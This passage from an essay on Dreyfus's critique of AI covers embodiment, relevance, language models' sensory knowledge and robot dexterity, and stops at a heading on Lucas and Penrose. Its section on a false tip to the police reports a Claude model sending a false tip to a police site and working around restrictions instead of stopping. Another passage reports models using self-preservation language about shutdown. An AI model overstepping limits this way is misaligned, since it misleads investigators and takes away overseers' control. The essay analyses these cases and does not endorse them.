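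These examples are of programs that maximise a single number, whereas language models sometimes object to their instructions. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of TasteVal's eight problems. Shakeri could reply that training just gave them another objective, and it probably did. But upbringing also shapes people's objections, and if every refusal counts as obedience to another objective, no behaviour could count against the claim. A more informative test would be to give models a harmful objective unlike any in their training and see whether they notice the harm.

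Shakeri also discusses patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 had nearly the opposite fault. It rarely abandoned an experiment partway through unless the code had gone wrong, whereas a model that lacked care in the way these patients do might be expected to dither. Shakeri accepts that a learned number can narrow the options as emotion does. If so, a model's lack of emotion need not impair its choices.

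Ackermann and Emanuilov predict more specifically that errors will cluster where people rely on living through time, having moods and using objects. In one of their examples, they told GPT-4 that a flashlight was in a drawer and its batteries were on a shelf, and it placed the flashlight on the shelf. In another, it completed a story about a man without an umbrella by having him reach for sunscreen because heavy rain was forecast.

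These predictions are more useful than most in this tradition because they could turn out to be false. But seven examples, one per category, do not show that errors cluster in those categories. To show that, someone would have to compare error rates there with those on equally difficult questions of other kinds. Ackermann and Emanuilov also concede that newer models are less likely to repeat one of the example errors, a story in which Aristotle learns from Galileo. They attribute the improvement to extra training and outside tools, which they say mask an unchanged fault. If training and tools could mask the fault in every task, it would not limit performance. Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, found it uneven, but wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

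They also argue that a model cannot refrain from answering when it lacks an answer, because it has to keep producing text. It does have to produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know".

Their evidence is better on whether anything matters to a model. They gave twelve models three versions of a statement about shutdown, ten times each. Ten models used more self-preservation language when a fictional history of reasoning came before the statement. Most used less when the statement came with a reminder that they had no self or goals. Because the models' apparent concern changes so easily with the surrounding text, it is poor evidence of real concern.

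### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed a series of unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

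A critic in Dreyfus's tradition could say that the model did not understand what a police tip is. A person who understands knows that a detective may spend hours following it up and that a family may be waiting for news. But a hoaxer knows this too and sends the tip anyway because he lacks restraint, and the model may have lacked restraint as well. Or it may have mistaken the website for part of a test, in which case it could still have understood what a tip is.

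We cannot tell from the tip alone which of these happened. Asking the model what a false tip might lead to would not settle it either, because the model could answer well from what people have written about police work. Dreyfus argued that knowing such facts is different from seeing that they matter now.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the task on a copy of the website and varying the signs that it was real. If the model stopped whenever those signs were clear, it probably misread its situation in July. If it wrote in its reasoning that detectives would act on the tip and went ahead anyway, the problem was more likely a lack of restraint. A lack of understanding would become more plausible if the model behaved the same way whatever the signs, and also failed to use them when asked only to predict what would happen next.

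A follower of Heidegger might reject the distinction and argue that, for someone who cares, seeing that a tip could mislead a murder inquiry is already a reason not to send it. The hoaxer is a problem for this reply, because he sends the tip even though he has a body, will die, and has plenty of things that matter to him.

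## Does intelligence need a body?

Dreyfus thought that people find what matters by having bodies, rather than by applying rules or searching lists of facts. He first argued this in "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" (1967), which he reworked as a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do*.

In that chapter, Dreyfus reversed an argument by René Descartes. Descartes thought people could always eventually tell a machine from a human, because each of a machine's parts suits one particular action, whereas reason can deal with any situation. He concluded that people have immaterial souls. Dreyfus replied that a modern computer has so many possible states that it is not clear how much Descartes's argument proves. He suggested that people might differ from machines in having an "involved, self-moving, material body" rather than an immaterial soul.

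### What the body contributes

Someone who reaches for a glass of water and sips milk by mistake is disoriented at first, and tastes neither water nor milk. She recovers because she is in the middle of a meal, which makes milk a plausible guess. Only then can she tell whether the milk is fresh or sour. Dreyfus took this to show that people recognise the whole first and the details afterwards. He thought the body makes this possible by supplying expectations. These expectations are only partly definite, give each detail its meaning, and carry over from one sense or limb to another.

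Speech was one of Dreyfus's main examples. People hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect, and programs of the 1960s could recognise only 20 to 100 sound patterns. He thought further progress was unlikely because a computer without a body would have to build up from definite details. He was right that expectations matter, but a machine without a body can get useful ones from recordings and text alone. Modern speech recognisers estimate which words are likely in context. In 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft built one that got 5.9% of words wrong in a standard set of telephone conversations, the same rate as professional transcribers.

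Dreyfus also described how a body could learn to move without doing geometry. If a person waves a hand about at random, touches something, and finds that this satisfies a need, she can touch it again just by following the principle "Do that again". The simulated bicycle rider learned in much the same way, although instead of needs it had only a penalty for falling over and a goal to reach. Dreyfus thought the calculations for controlling a mechanical arm would be too slow for ping-pong. Papert ridiculed this argument in 1968, and robots have since learned to play the game.

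### Robots, a video game and a rabbit's nose

By 2007 Dreyfus was basing his account on what Merleau-Ponty called the intentional arc, a loop between a person with a body and the world as it looks to them. Experience changes how things look, and how they look prompts the next action. For example, a newcomer to a city sees a row of similar streets, but a few months later one of them simply looks like the way home.

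Dreyfus thought that this loop keeps the frame problem from arising. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but feels drawn to open the windows if the room gets too warm. She doesn't have to work out that writing on the board leaves the windows as they were. Past experience has made some changes stand out, and she treats everything else as unchanged.

He then considered three attempts to build or model something like this. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal map that could go out of date. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, as ants might, and did not learn. He concluded that Brooks had avoided the frame problem without solving it. Brooks later joined a project to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which according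 to Dreyfus achieved none of its goals. Dreyfus blamed the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success is a step towards the final goal. His brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which penguins and the player kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented blocks by their role at the time, roughly "the block I could kick now", rather than tracking each one as a separate object, so any block could fill that role. Dreyfus thought that, in this respect, Agre had understood Heidegger's account of tools better than Dreyfus himself had at the time. But a rule still determined Pengi's response to each role, the program learned nothing from playing, and its programmers had decided in advance what could matter in the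 game.

Dreyfus had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits smell. In this model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds a carrot. The better the carrot satisfies its hunger, the more the connections strengthen between neurons that were active together. When the rabbit next meets a similar smell, activity across the whole olfactory bulb (the part of the brain that first receives smells) settles into a pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman argued that the pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, such as something to eat, not just which chemicals are present. He also found that when a rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for all the others shifted. So the rabbit has no separate stored facts to search and update.

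The shifting patterns do not require a body, because training an artificial neural network on one new example can also change its responses to many others. The rabbit's needs are harder to reproduce, since they determine which experiences strengthen its connections. Finding carrots by smell is also much simpler than seeing that a jockey's quarrel might affect a race. Dreyfus acknowledged that Freeman's model was far from human intelligence, but he still thought it gave reason to believe that the general problem of relevance was no longer a mystery. His warning against assuming that early successes are first steps towards human intelligence applies here too.

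Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could run Freeman's model. The remaining obstacle, he argued, was that things matter to people because of their particular needs, size, ways of moving and culture. To learn to act intelligently in the human world, a program would therefore need a model of a body very like ours, with similar desires, pleasures and pains. He thought computers containing such detailed models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

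This is a prediction about engineering, not an argument for a limit in principle. It also assumes that engineers must give a machine a model of the human body before it can respond to what matters to people. Language models have learned some of what matters to people from human writing, though no one gave them such a model.

### Acquiring intelligence and using it

The claim that intelligence needs a body could mean that a learner needs one to *acquire* intelligence, or that an agent needs one to *exercise* intelligence it already has. It could also mean only that a machine needs a body like ours to have *human concerns*. This last version would not rule out an intelligent machine that cared about nothing, or about very different things.

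Stephen Hawking worked as a physicist for decades while almost completely paralysed, so people can exercise great intelligence with very little movement, at least in work that consists of thinking and communicating. Hawking still had a living body with needs, so his case doesn't show that a person could do without one. Language models are better evidence that intelligence doesn't need a body, since they write programs and analyse data without one. Physical work requires something to act with, but that is true of any machine, however intelligent.

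Hawking had learned to think and speak with a healthy body, so his case doesn't show whether someone could acquire intelligence without one. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests that movement can be essential for learning. They raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten of each pair walked around, and its movement carried the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked blinked at approaching objects and avoided a steep drop. The carried kittens did not, until they had spent some time moving around freely.

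Kittens need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight. But this is a bodily skill, and the experiment behind the finding did not test whether a learner must move to acquire language or judgement.

### Madeleine

Doug Lenat, an American AI researcher who led a long project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer, thought one of Oliver Sacks's patients was a counterexample to Dreyfus's argument. Sacks, a neurologist, described a woman he called Madeleine, who was blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. Other people had always read to her and looked after her, and at sixty she had never used her hands for anything, yet she was intelligent and spoke fluently. She later learned to use her hands and became a sculptor, but she had been fluent long before. Lenat argued that if Madeleine could become fluent through conversation, a computer without a humanlike body could too.

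In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) looks back on the debate with Dreyfus that followed. Collins had sided with Lenat because the case fitted his idea of interactional expertise, an understanding of a practice gained by talking to the people who do it. He had acquired some himself by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered questions about the field, and nine specialists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

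In a related experiment, Collins and his colleagues asked colour-blind people to answer questions as if they saw colours normally, and judges mostly could not pick them out. The colour-blind people had spent their lives among others who talked about colour. People without perfect pitch did badly at pretending to have it, probably because they had heard much less talk about what having it is like.

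Dreyfus held that nobody could understand a practice without being skilled at it. According to Collins, this view committed Dreyfus to saying that nobody could be a good sports coach without having played at the highest level. The view also makes it hard to explain how specialists work together, since a physicist who designs mirrors can't do the job of colleagues who analyse data but still has to understand them. The evidence favours Collins on this point.

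In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), Collins explains this by arguing that a language depends on the bodies of the community that speaks it, but an individual can learn it without having such a body. Dreyfus had argued that a talking lion would not share our concept of a chair, because its legs bend differently. Collins replied that this mattered only because the lion's companions would also be lions, and that a talking lion cub raised among people would learn about chairs from them.

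In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) objected that Collins misunderstood embodiment. Selinger developed an objection about Madeleine in a later exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007). Although she could do little with her body, she had one, and she had a sense of up and down, front and back, and movement. A computer on a desk has none of these, so it is not disembodied in the way she was. This is a good objection to Lenat. But as Collins points out, nobody in the debate said how many of these senses a person could lack and still become intelligent.

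Collins partly changed his mind in 2020. Cats and dogs grow up surrounded by human conversation and never learn to join in, so immersion in a language is not enough to learn it. Madeleine had a human brain, which had evolved in a species with human bodies. A computer starts without such a brain, and Collins thought it possible that only a brain that developed in a suitable body could learn a language as she did. He left open whether engineers could build an artificial equivalent, and wrote that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was promising but "not there yet".

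Language models have since become fluent without a body or an evolved brain, but they learned very differently from Madeleine. A person would need about 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, according to an estimate cited in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). A body may therefore make learning much more efficient, even if it isn't necessary for fluency. The training text also came from people with bodies. If a language does depend on the bodies of its speakers, a model trained on their writing depends on those bodies too.

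### What people born blind know about sight

People born blind show how much someone can learn about a sense they have never had. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people who had been blind from early in life to judge, from the names alone, how similar colours were. A map of the colours based on their answers was close to the colour circle that sighted people produce.

Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) compared how 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people judged the meanings of verbs. The blind participants distinguished "peek" from "stare" and "flash" from "glow" much as the sighted participants did. They also agreed with one another more than the sighted participants did about verbs of touch and sound, so experience seems to make some difference.

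Blind people might have learned all this by remembering what sighted people said. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny tested this explanation in 2019 by asking 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort animals by appearance. The groups mostly agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but not about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe, so if the blind participants had relied on descriptions, they should have done best on colour. The researchers concluded that the blind participants had worked out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

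In 2021 Kim, Bedny and colleagues found something similar for everyday objects. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow. But both groups inferred that two bananas are more likely to be the same colour than two cars are, and gave similar reasons. The blind participants lacked some particular facts but understood how colour works.

A person may still know something without it coming to mind. Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2007) asked people which fruits and vegetables were most alike. Colour influenced the judgements of sighted people but not those of people born blind, even when the blind participants knew what colour each item was.

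These studies are strong evidence that a person can understand a good deal about sight without seeing. They provide less evidence about understanding without a body, because all the participants could touch, hear and move. A blind person can learn a banana's shape and weight by holding it.

### What language models know about the senses

Xu and colleagues asked four language models, which have no bodily experience, to rate about 4,442 words, and compared the ratings with those of more than 4,000 people. Seven of the scales, such as how exciting a word is and how good or bad its meaning is, did not ask about particular senses or movements. Six asked how strongly people experience what a word refers to through a sense such as smell, and five asked how much they experience it by moving a part of the body such as the legs.

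People don't agree perfectly on such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used agreement between individual people as the standard. A model met this standard on a given scale if its ratings' agreement with people's was not detectably lower than people's agreement with one another.

| Type of scale | Comparisons in which a model met the standard | Scales on which GPT-4 met it |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
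| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 was the only model that met the standard on any scale for senses or movement. It had learned from images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 had learned from text alone. In an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, the models rated how strongly people experience things by sight. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.27, and GPT-4's at 0.76. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and people ranked the words identically.) GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight.

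We would expect this pattern if sensory experience contributes something that is hard to learn from text. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so we can't be sure that the images caused the improvement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, add that language may already contain a lot of sensory information, which would make it hard to separate the contributions of language and sensory experience. It would also help to have ratings from people who lack the relevant experience, such as people who have never been able to use their legs. If their ratings also differed from other people's, this would support the idea that the models' ratings differ because the models lack bodily experience.

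A newer experiment suggests that models can close much of the gap without new senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They measured how closely the relations between words in the model's ratings matched those in people's ratings. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words, to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model also got better at rating movement.

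Before this training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight had a correlation of about −0.08 with people's. It too can process images, so learning from images doesn't guarantee humanlike ratings. The extra training also had limited benefits. When Wu and colleagues used similar information in the form of questions and answers, the model's ratings improved only slightly. The model may have learned how to do a particular task, using ratings from people who can smell and kick, more than it learned what smelling or kicking something is like.

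### Human concerns

The remaining claim is that a machine needs a body like ours to care about what people care about. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *The Grounding Gap*. They asked 21 language models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". People doing this task often mention feelings and other inner states. The models mentioned these much less and gave many more verbal associations.

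For each noun, the researchers calculated what share of the answers concerned the senses and movement, inner states, social life, or verbal associations, then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, while the correlation between two groups of people would have been about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

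The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly a word related to emotion, touch and so on. Their best correlation on this task was 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people, and larger models did improve. So the models contain quite a lot of information about which words people connect with feelings, but do not use it as people do when answering freely. This partly resembles the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but did not group fruit by colour.

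Lack of a body may be only part of the explanation. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models were moderately closer to people before companies trained them to follow instructions. The models had no body before or after that training, so something else must have changed their answers. Unusual associations also don't make a judgement worse. Someone who thinks of courts before anger when she hears "justice" may still be a good judge.

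The claim about human concerns is nevertheless the most plausible of the three. Hunger, pain and tiredness shape much of what people want, and a machine that cannot feel them does not share those wants, however well it describes them. It can still take those wants into account. A nurse who has never given birth can learn from her patients to recognise when a labour is going badly, and a model can learn from what patients and nurses have recorded. But it may miss what people rarely mention, such as how a chair feels after an hour.

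## How much bodily skill have robots acquired?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. People now call this Moravec's paradox. It is roughly what we would expect if Dreyfus was right that AI researchers had left out the body.

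Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas he suggested that abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old. The older skills are so refined that people use them without effort or awareness, which makes them hard to copy. Arithmetic feels hard because people haven't had time to evolve a talent for it.

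Moravec's explanation is incomplete, because recognising objects by sight is also an ancient skill, and neural networks became good at it in the 2010s, years before they could prove important new theorems. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on and doesn't predict what will be hard for machines. Even if Moravec was right, he explained only why bodily skill takes so much work to reproduce. Bodily skill evolved without anyone understanding it, so engineers may not need to understand it fully to reproduce it.

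### From camera image to movement

Engineers traditionally wrote separate code for each task a robot had to do. Many robots now run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind pairs one with another model that plans the work and, as The Robot Report describes, communicates with people. Suppose someone asks such a robot to clear a table. The process goes roughly like this, with figures that are only illustrative:

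1. The planning model receives the request and the camera images, and breaks the job into steps such as "put the mug on the shelf". Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an early version could look at a coffee mug and work out how to grip the handle and approach it safely.
2. The action model receives the current step, new images and the angle of every joint. It turns all of these into lists of numbers and combines them by attention, much as a language model combines words.
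3. It then produces a short series of targets for the joints. It might set 50 targets per joint for the next second, one of which puts the elbow at 42°.
4. A simpler controller compares each joint with its target hundreds of times a second. If the elbow is at 40°, the controller drives the motor in proportion to the 2° gap and eases off as the gap closes.
5. Before the series runs out, the action model takes in new images and produces another. If the mug has slipped, the new targets can correct for it.
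6. Once the images show the mug on the shelf, the planning model moves on to the next step.

Nobody has to write rules for handling a mug, because the action model learns mostly from demonstrations. A person operates the robot by remote control and repeats a short activity hundreds of times while a computer records the images and joint positions. Training then adjusts the network until its movements resemble the person's. One weakness is that a small mistake can put the robot in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, which leaves it with nothing to imitate.

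Walking and balancing are well suited to trial and error in simulation, because a simulated robot can fall over millions of times without breaking. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, an NVIDIA controller that learned in simulation and then operated a real humanoid robot without further training. HOVER can turn general movement instructions from a vision-language-action model into rapid motor signals. Real robots can learn by trial and error too, but more slowly and with more damage.

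General language models have also begun to control robots. In Anthropic's tests, earlier models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could do real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tried several ways of connecting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot. When Astra chose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test, a poor result that is consistent with Dreyfus's views. When it worked from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control code.

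### What robots could do by late 2026

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

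The robotics company XDOF runs its Ember-0 test on real robots, with a two-armed machine attempting each of 16 tasks 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports the results of two versions of Astra released about two months apart.

Google DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested a humanoid robot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets from bins and packed them into containers in the order the line needed them. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the action model that controlled the robot's arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

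| Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 | 61% |
| Ten simulated tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 | 100 | 43% |
| Putting a dish in a simulated dishwasher, all models | 90 | 6% |
| 16 tasks on a real robot, GPT-6 Astra | 480 | 19.6% |
| 16 tasks on a real robot, GPT-6.2 Astra | 480 | 41.2% |
| Packing car parts on production lines, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Undisclosed | 96% |

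Something like Moravec's pattern appears within the simulated tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at adding numbers on an abacus and playing a given melody on a toy piano, but no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra always fitted a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, so the difficulty isn't movement in general. Laundry may be harder because cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

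Even a long run of failures is a poor guide to what the next model can do. In XDOF's test, all 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt had failed, which put the models' combined success rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra then unfolded the T-shirt and tied a knot in a rope, another task no earlier model had completed.

The result from the car factories is the highest in the table, but it covers one narrow job. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, says that a few weeks of further training greatly improved the model's performance, and that little of it was lost when the robot moved to the real line (reported in 宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A 96% success rate still means one failure in 25. If that rate applied to each bracket independently, the robot would get through 20 brackets without a mistake only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

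According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts in DeepMind's other tests, up from 0% for the previous model. It took down a hanging cup in 75% of attempts, up from 29%, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, up from 0%.

Progress has been uneven over time as well. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) follows five sets of robot tasks and measures the share that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Tasks needing precision showed no measurable progress during that year, and then improved sharply. Two general language models now lead Playground's ranking, ahead of every model built specially for robots. But three months is a short period to forecast from. Robots are also still slow, and they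 fail at most of the tasks that Playground tracks on real machines.

Some of the delay comes from the language models, which take time to produce commands and send them over the internet. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by a researcher at MIT, suggests that this delay and the models' unreliability can probably be overcome, but warns that unreliability matters especially where safety is at stake.

A robot's success in one laboratory may not carry over to other places. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes it had not been trained in, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms, though not always successfully. The company found that a model trained in about 100 places did nearly as well in a new place as a model that had also trained there. This is encouraging evidence that robots can use household skills in unfamiliar rooms. But the tasks were of familiar kinds, such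 as putting dishes in a sink, and new kinds of task would have been a harder test.

### Numb fingertips

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoid robots are learning from the wrong data. He points out that companies train them largely on videos of people using their hands, and these videos don't record touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and some of them detect the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slip.

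Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally picks up, and takes four times as long to light it.

Brooks also disputes the view that enough data will solve the problem, as it did for speech, images and language. He argues that engineers in those fields first put the data into a suitable form, which they could do because people had long been recording sounds, pictures and words for others. Nobody has comparable experience of recording touch and playing it back. He also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn which action to take from their current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concluded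 that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, but the evidence about human hands doesn't depend on his motives. It shows that touch makes people faster and more reliable. But the woman still lit the match, using her sight and the forces she could feel through her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned the skill with normal fingertips. So we can't tell from the videos how much touch a robot needs, or whether it needs touch to learn.

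In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of tests for humanoids says that Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using vision alone, after training on more demonstrations. He had expected both tasks to require a sense of force, and says he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with cameras and simple grippers. A robot without touch sensors may still get some information about force, because a joint that stops short of its target has probably met resistance.

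These successes weaken Brooks's claim that visual data cannot be enough, at least for tasks like these. They are weaker evidence about tasks where the camera's view is blocked, such as finding a key at the bottom of a bag. Pairing a planning model with an action model partly addresses his complaint about plans, but a planner that relies on images still can't adjust a plan by touch.

### A hundred thousand years of data

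Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more worried about the quantity of data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of language and images. The largest set of robot demonstrations at the time contained about one year of data, which a team had collected in under a year. At roughly that rate, collecting that much robot data would take 100,000 years.

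The rate depends on how many robots are recording. If *D* is the number of years of data wanted, *N* the number of robots and *f* the fraction of the time that each one records, the wait in years is

*T* = *D* / (*N* × *f*)

Goldberg's figure corresponds to two robots recording half the time, so that *N* × *f* = 1. At the same recording rate, 10,000 robots would cut the wait to 20 years, and 100,000 would cut it to two. Fleets of that size would be expensive, but no law of nature rules them out.

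Goldberg's solution is to give robots paid work and save the data. He would combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as explicit calculations of geometry and force, to make the robots reliable enough for customers. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 200,000 hours (about 23 years) of data from machines that sort parcels, according to MIT LIDS. However, sorting parcels would not teach a robot to fold a shirt, so the work would also have to become more varied.

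He is less hopeful about shortcuts such as video and simulation. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from it. Simulation works well for walking and even backflips, but when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass. For the same reason, the 61% in Artificial Analysis's simulation may not carry over to a real kitchen.

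The estimate also assumes that training robots takes as much robot data as training language models took text and images. Toddlers learn to handle objects within a few years, although evolution has given them a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's score on real robots even though nobody had anything close to 100,000 years of robot data. It probably relied a good deal on what it had learned from text, images and code. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only how soon.

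### Telling a shortage from a barrier

Brooks and Goldberg both describe practical limits, which better sensors, more varied data and new ways of learning could remove. Recent progress is consistent with that view. A follower of Dreyfus could still suspect that more demonstrations won't be enough, because a robot has no thirst and nothing to lose if it drops the glass.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could build hands with touch sensors about as good as human skin and train copies of the same robot on different amounts of data. They could switch off the sensors in some copies, much as Johansson's laboratory numbed the woman's fingertips. Then they could test all the robots in unfamiliar homes, on tasks where cameras are little help, such as finding a key in a full bag or fastening a button behind someone's neck.

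If robots' success rates kept rising with more data and better touch sensing, the problem would look like a shortage of data or touch sensing. If success levelled off far below human performance across different robots and learning methods, we would have more reason to think that needs or vulnerability matter for skill. Researchers could then test that idea by building robots that must keep themselves charged and undamaged, and checking whether they learn better. Even if those robots also fell short, that would not prove that every possible machine must fail.

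## Is there a mathematical proof that machines cannot do it?

Dreyfus conceded in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain. Later writers have tried to show that mathematics or physics rules out machines with human abilities.

These arguments concern several different claims. A proof that nobody can copy a nurse's brain, or that no machine can match her in every respect, would not rule out a machine that matches or outperforms her at recognising infections.

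### Simulating a brain

Dreyfus's concession assumes that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a computer could simulate any physical system. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch made the second assumption precise. He showed that an ordinary computer cannot exactly simulate systems that obey quantum mechanics, and described a universal quantum computer that could. Nobody has proved that the second assumption holds for everything in nature, but no known process in the brain violates it.

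If both assumptions are true, a computer could copy a person's brain, and a good enough copy would match the person's behaviour. But this does not explain how to make the copy, and Dreyfus thought it gave AI researchers no reason for optimism. He pointed out that a chemical solution might settle within moments into a state that a computer would need centuries to calculate.

That objection is much weaker now. The fastest computer of 1965 did about 3 million calculations a second, and today's fastest supercomputers do more than 10¹⁸. If many processors can share the work, a calculation that would have taken the 1965 machine a century would now take about a hundredth of a second. His other objection has held up better, because nobody can yet write down the equations and starting state for a whole brain.

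### Bremermann's bound

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus added an argument that even future computers might never be fast enough. He relied on a limit that the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann had published in 1962. A mass *m* contains energy *mc*², where *c* is the speed of light. Quantum mechanics limits how often a system with that much energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. The limit is roughly *mc*²/*h* times a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. For one gram, this gives

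*mc*²/*h* ≈ (0.001 × (3 × 10⁸)²) / (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁷

Bremermann argued that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. He calculated that a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could not process more than 10⁹³ bits. Dreyfus concluded that, if this was right, the laws of physics might make it impossible to simulate the brain as a physical system.

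The limit does rule out some methods. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking 63 moves ahead in chess would mean examining about 10⁹³ lines of play. In the standard method of exact quantum simulation, each extra particle at least doubles how many numbers the computer must store, so about 309 particles already require 10⁹³ numbers. A brain has around 10²⁶ atoms, so no ordinary computer will ever simulate one in this way.

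But a useful simulation may need far less detail. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, and the simulation updates each one 1,000 times a second, processing 10,000 bits each time. That comes to 10²² bits a second. Bremermann's limit for one gram of computer is about 10²⁵ times higher. Nobody knows whether this much detail would be enough. However, the brain weighs about 1,400 grams and is subject to the same limit, so the limit cannot show that thinking requires more processing than matter allows. Dreyfus's argument therefore counts only against copying a brain particle by particle on an ordinary computer.

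### Lucas and Penrose

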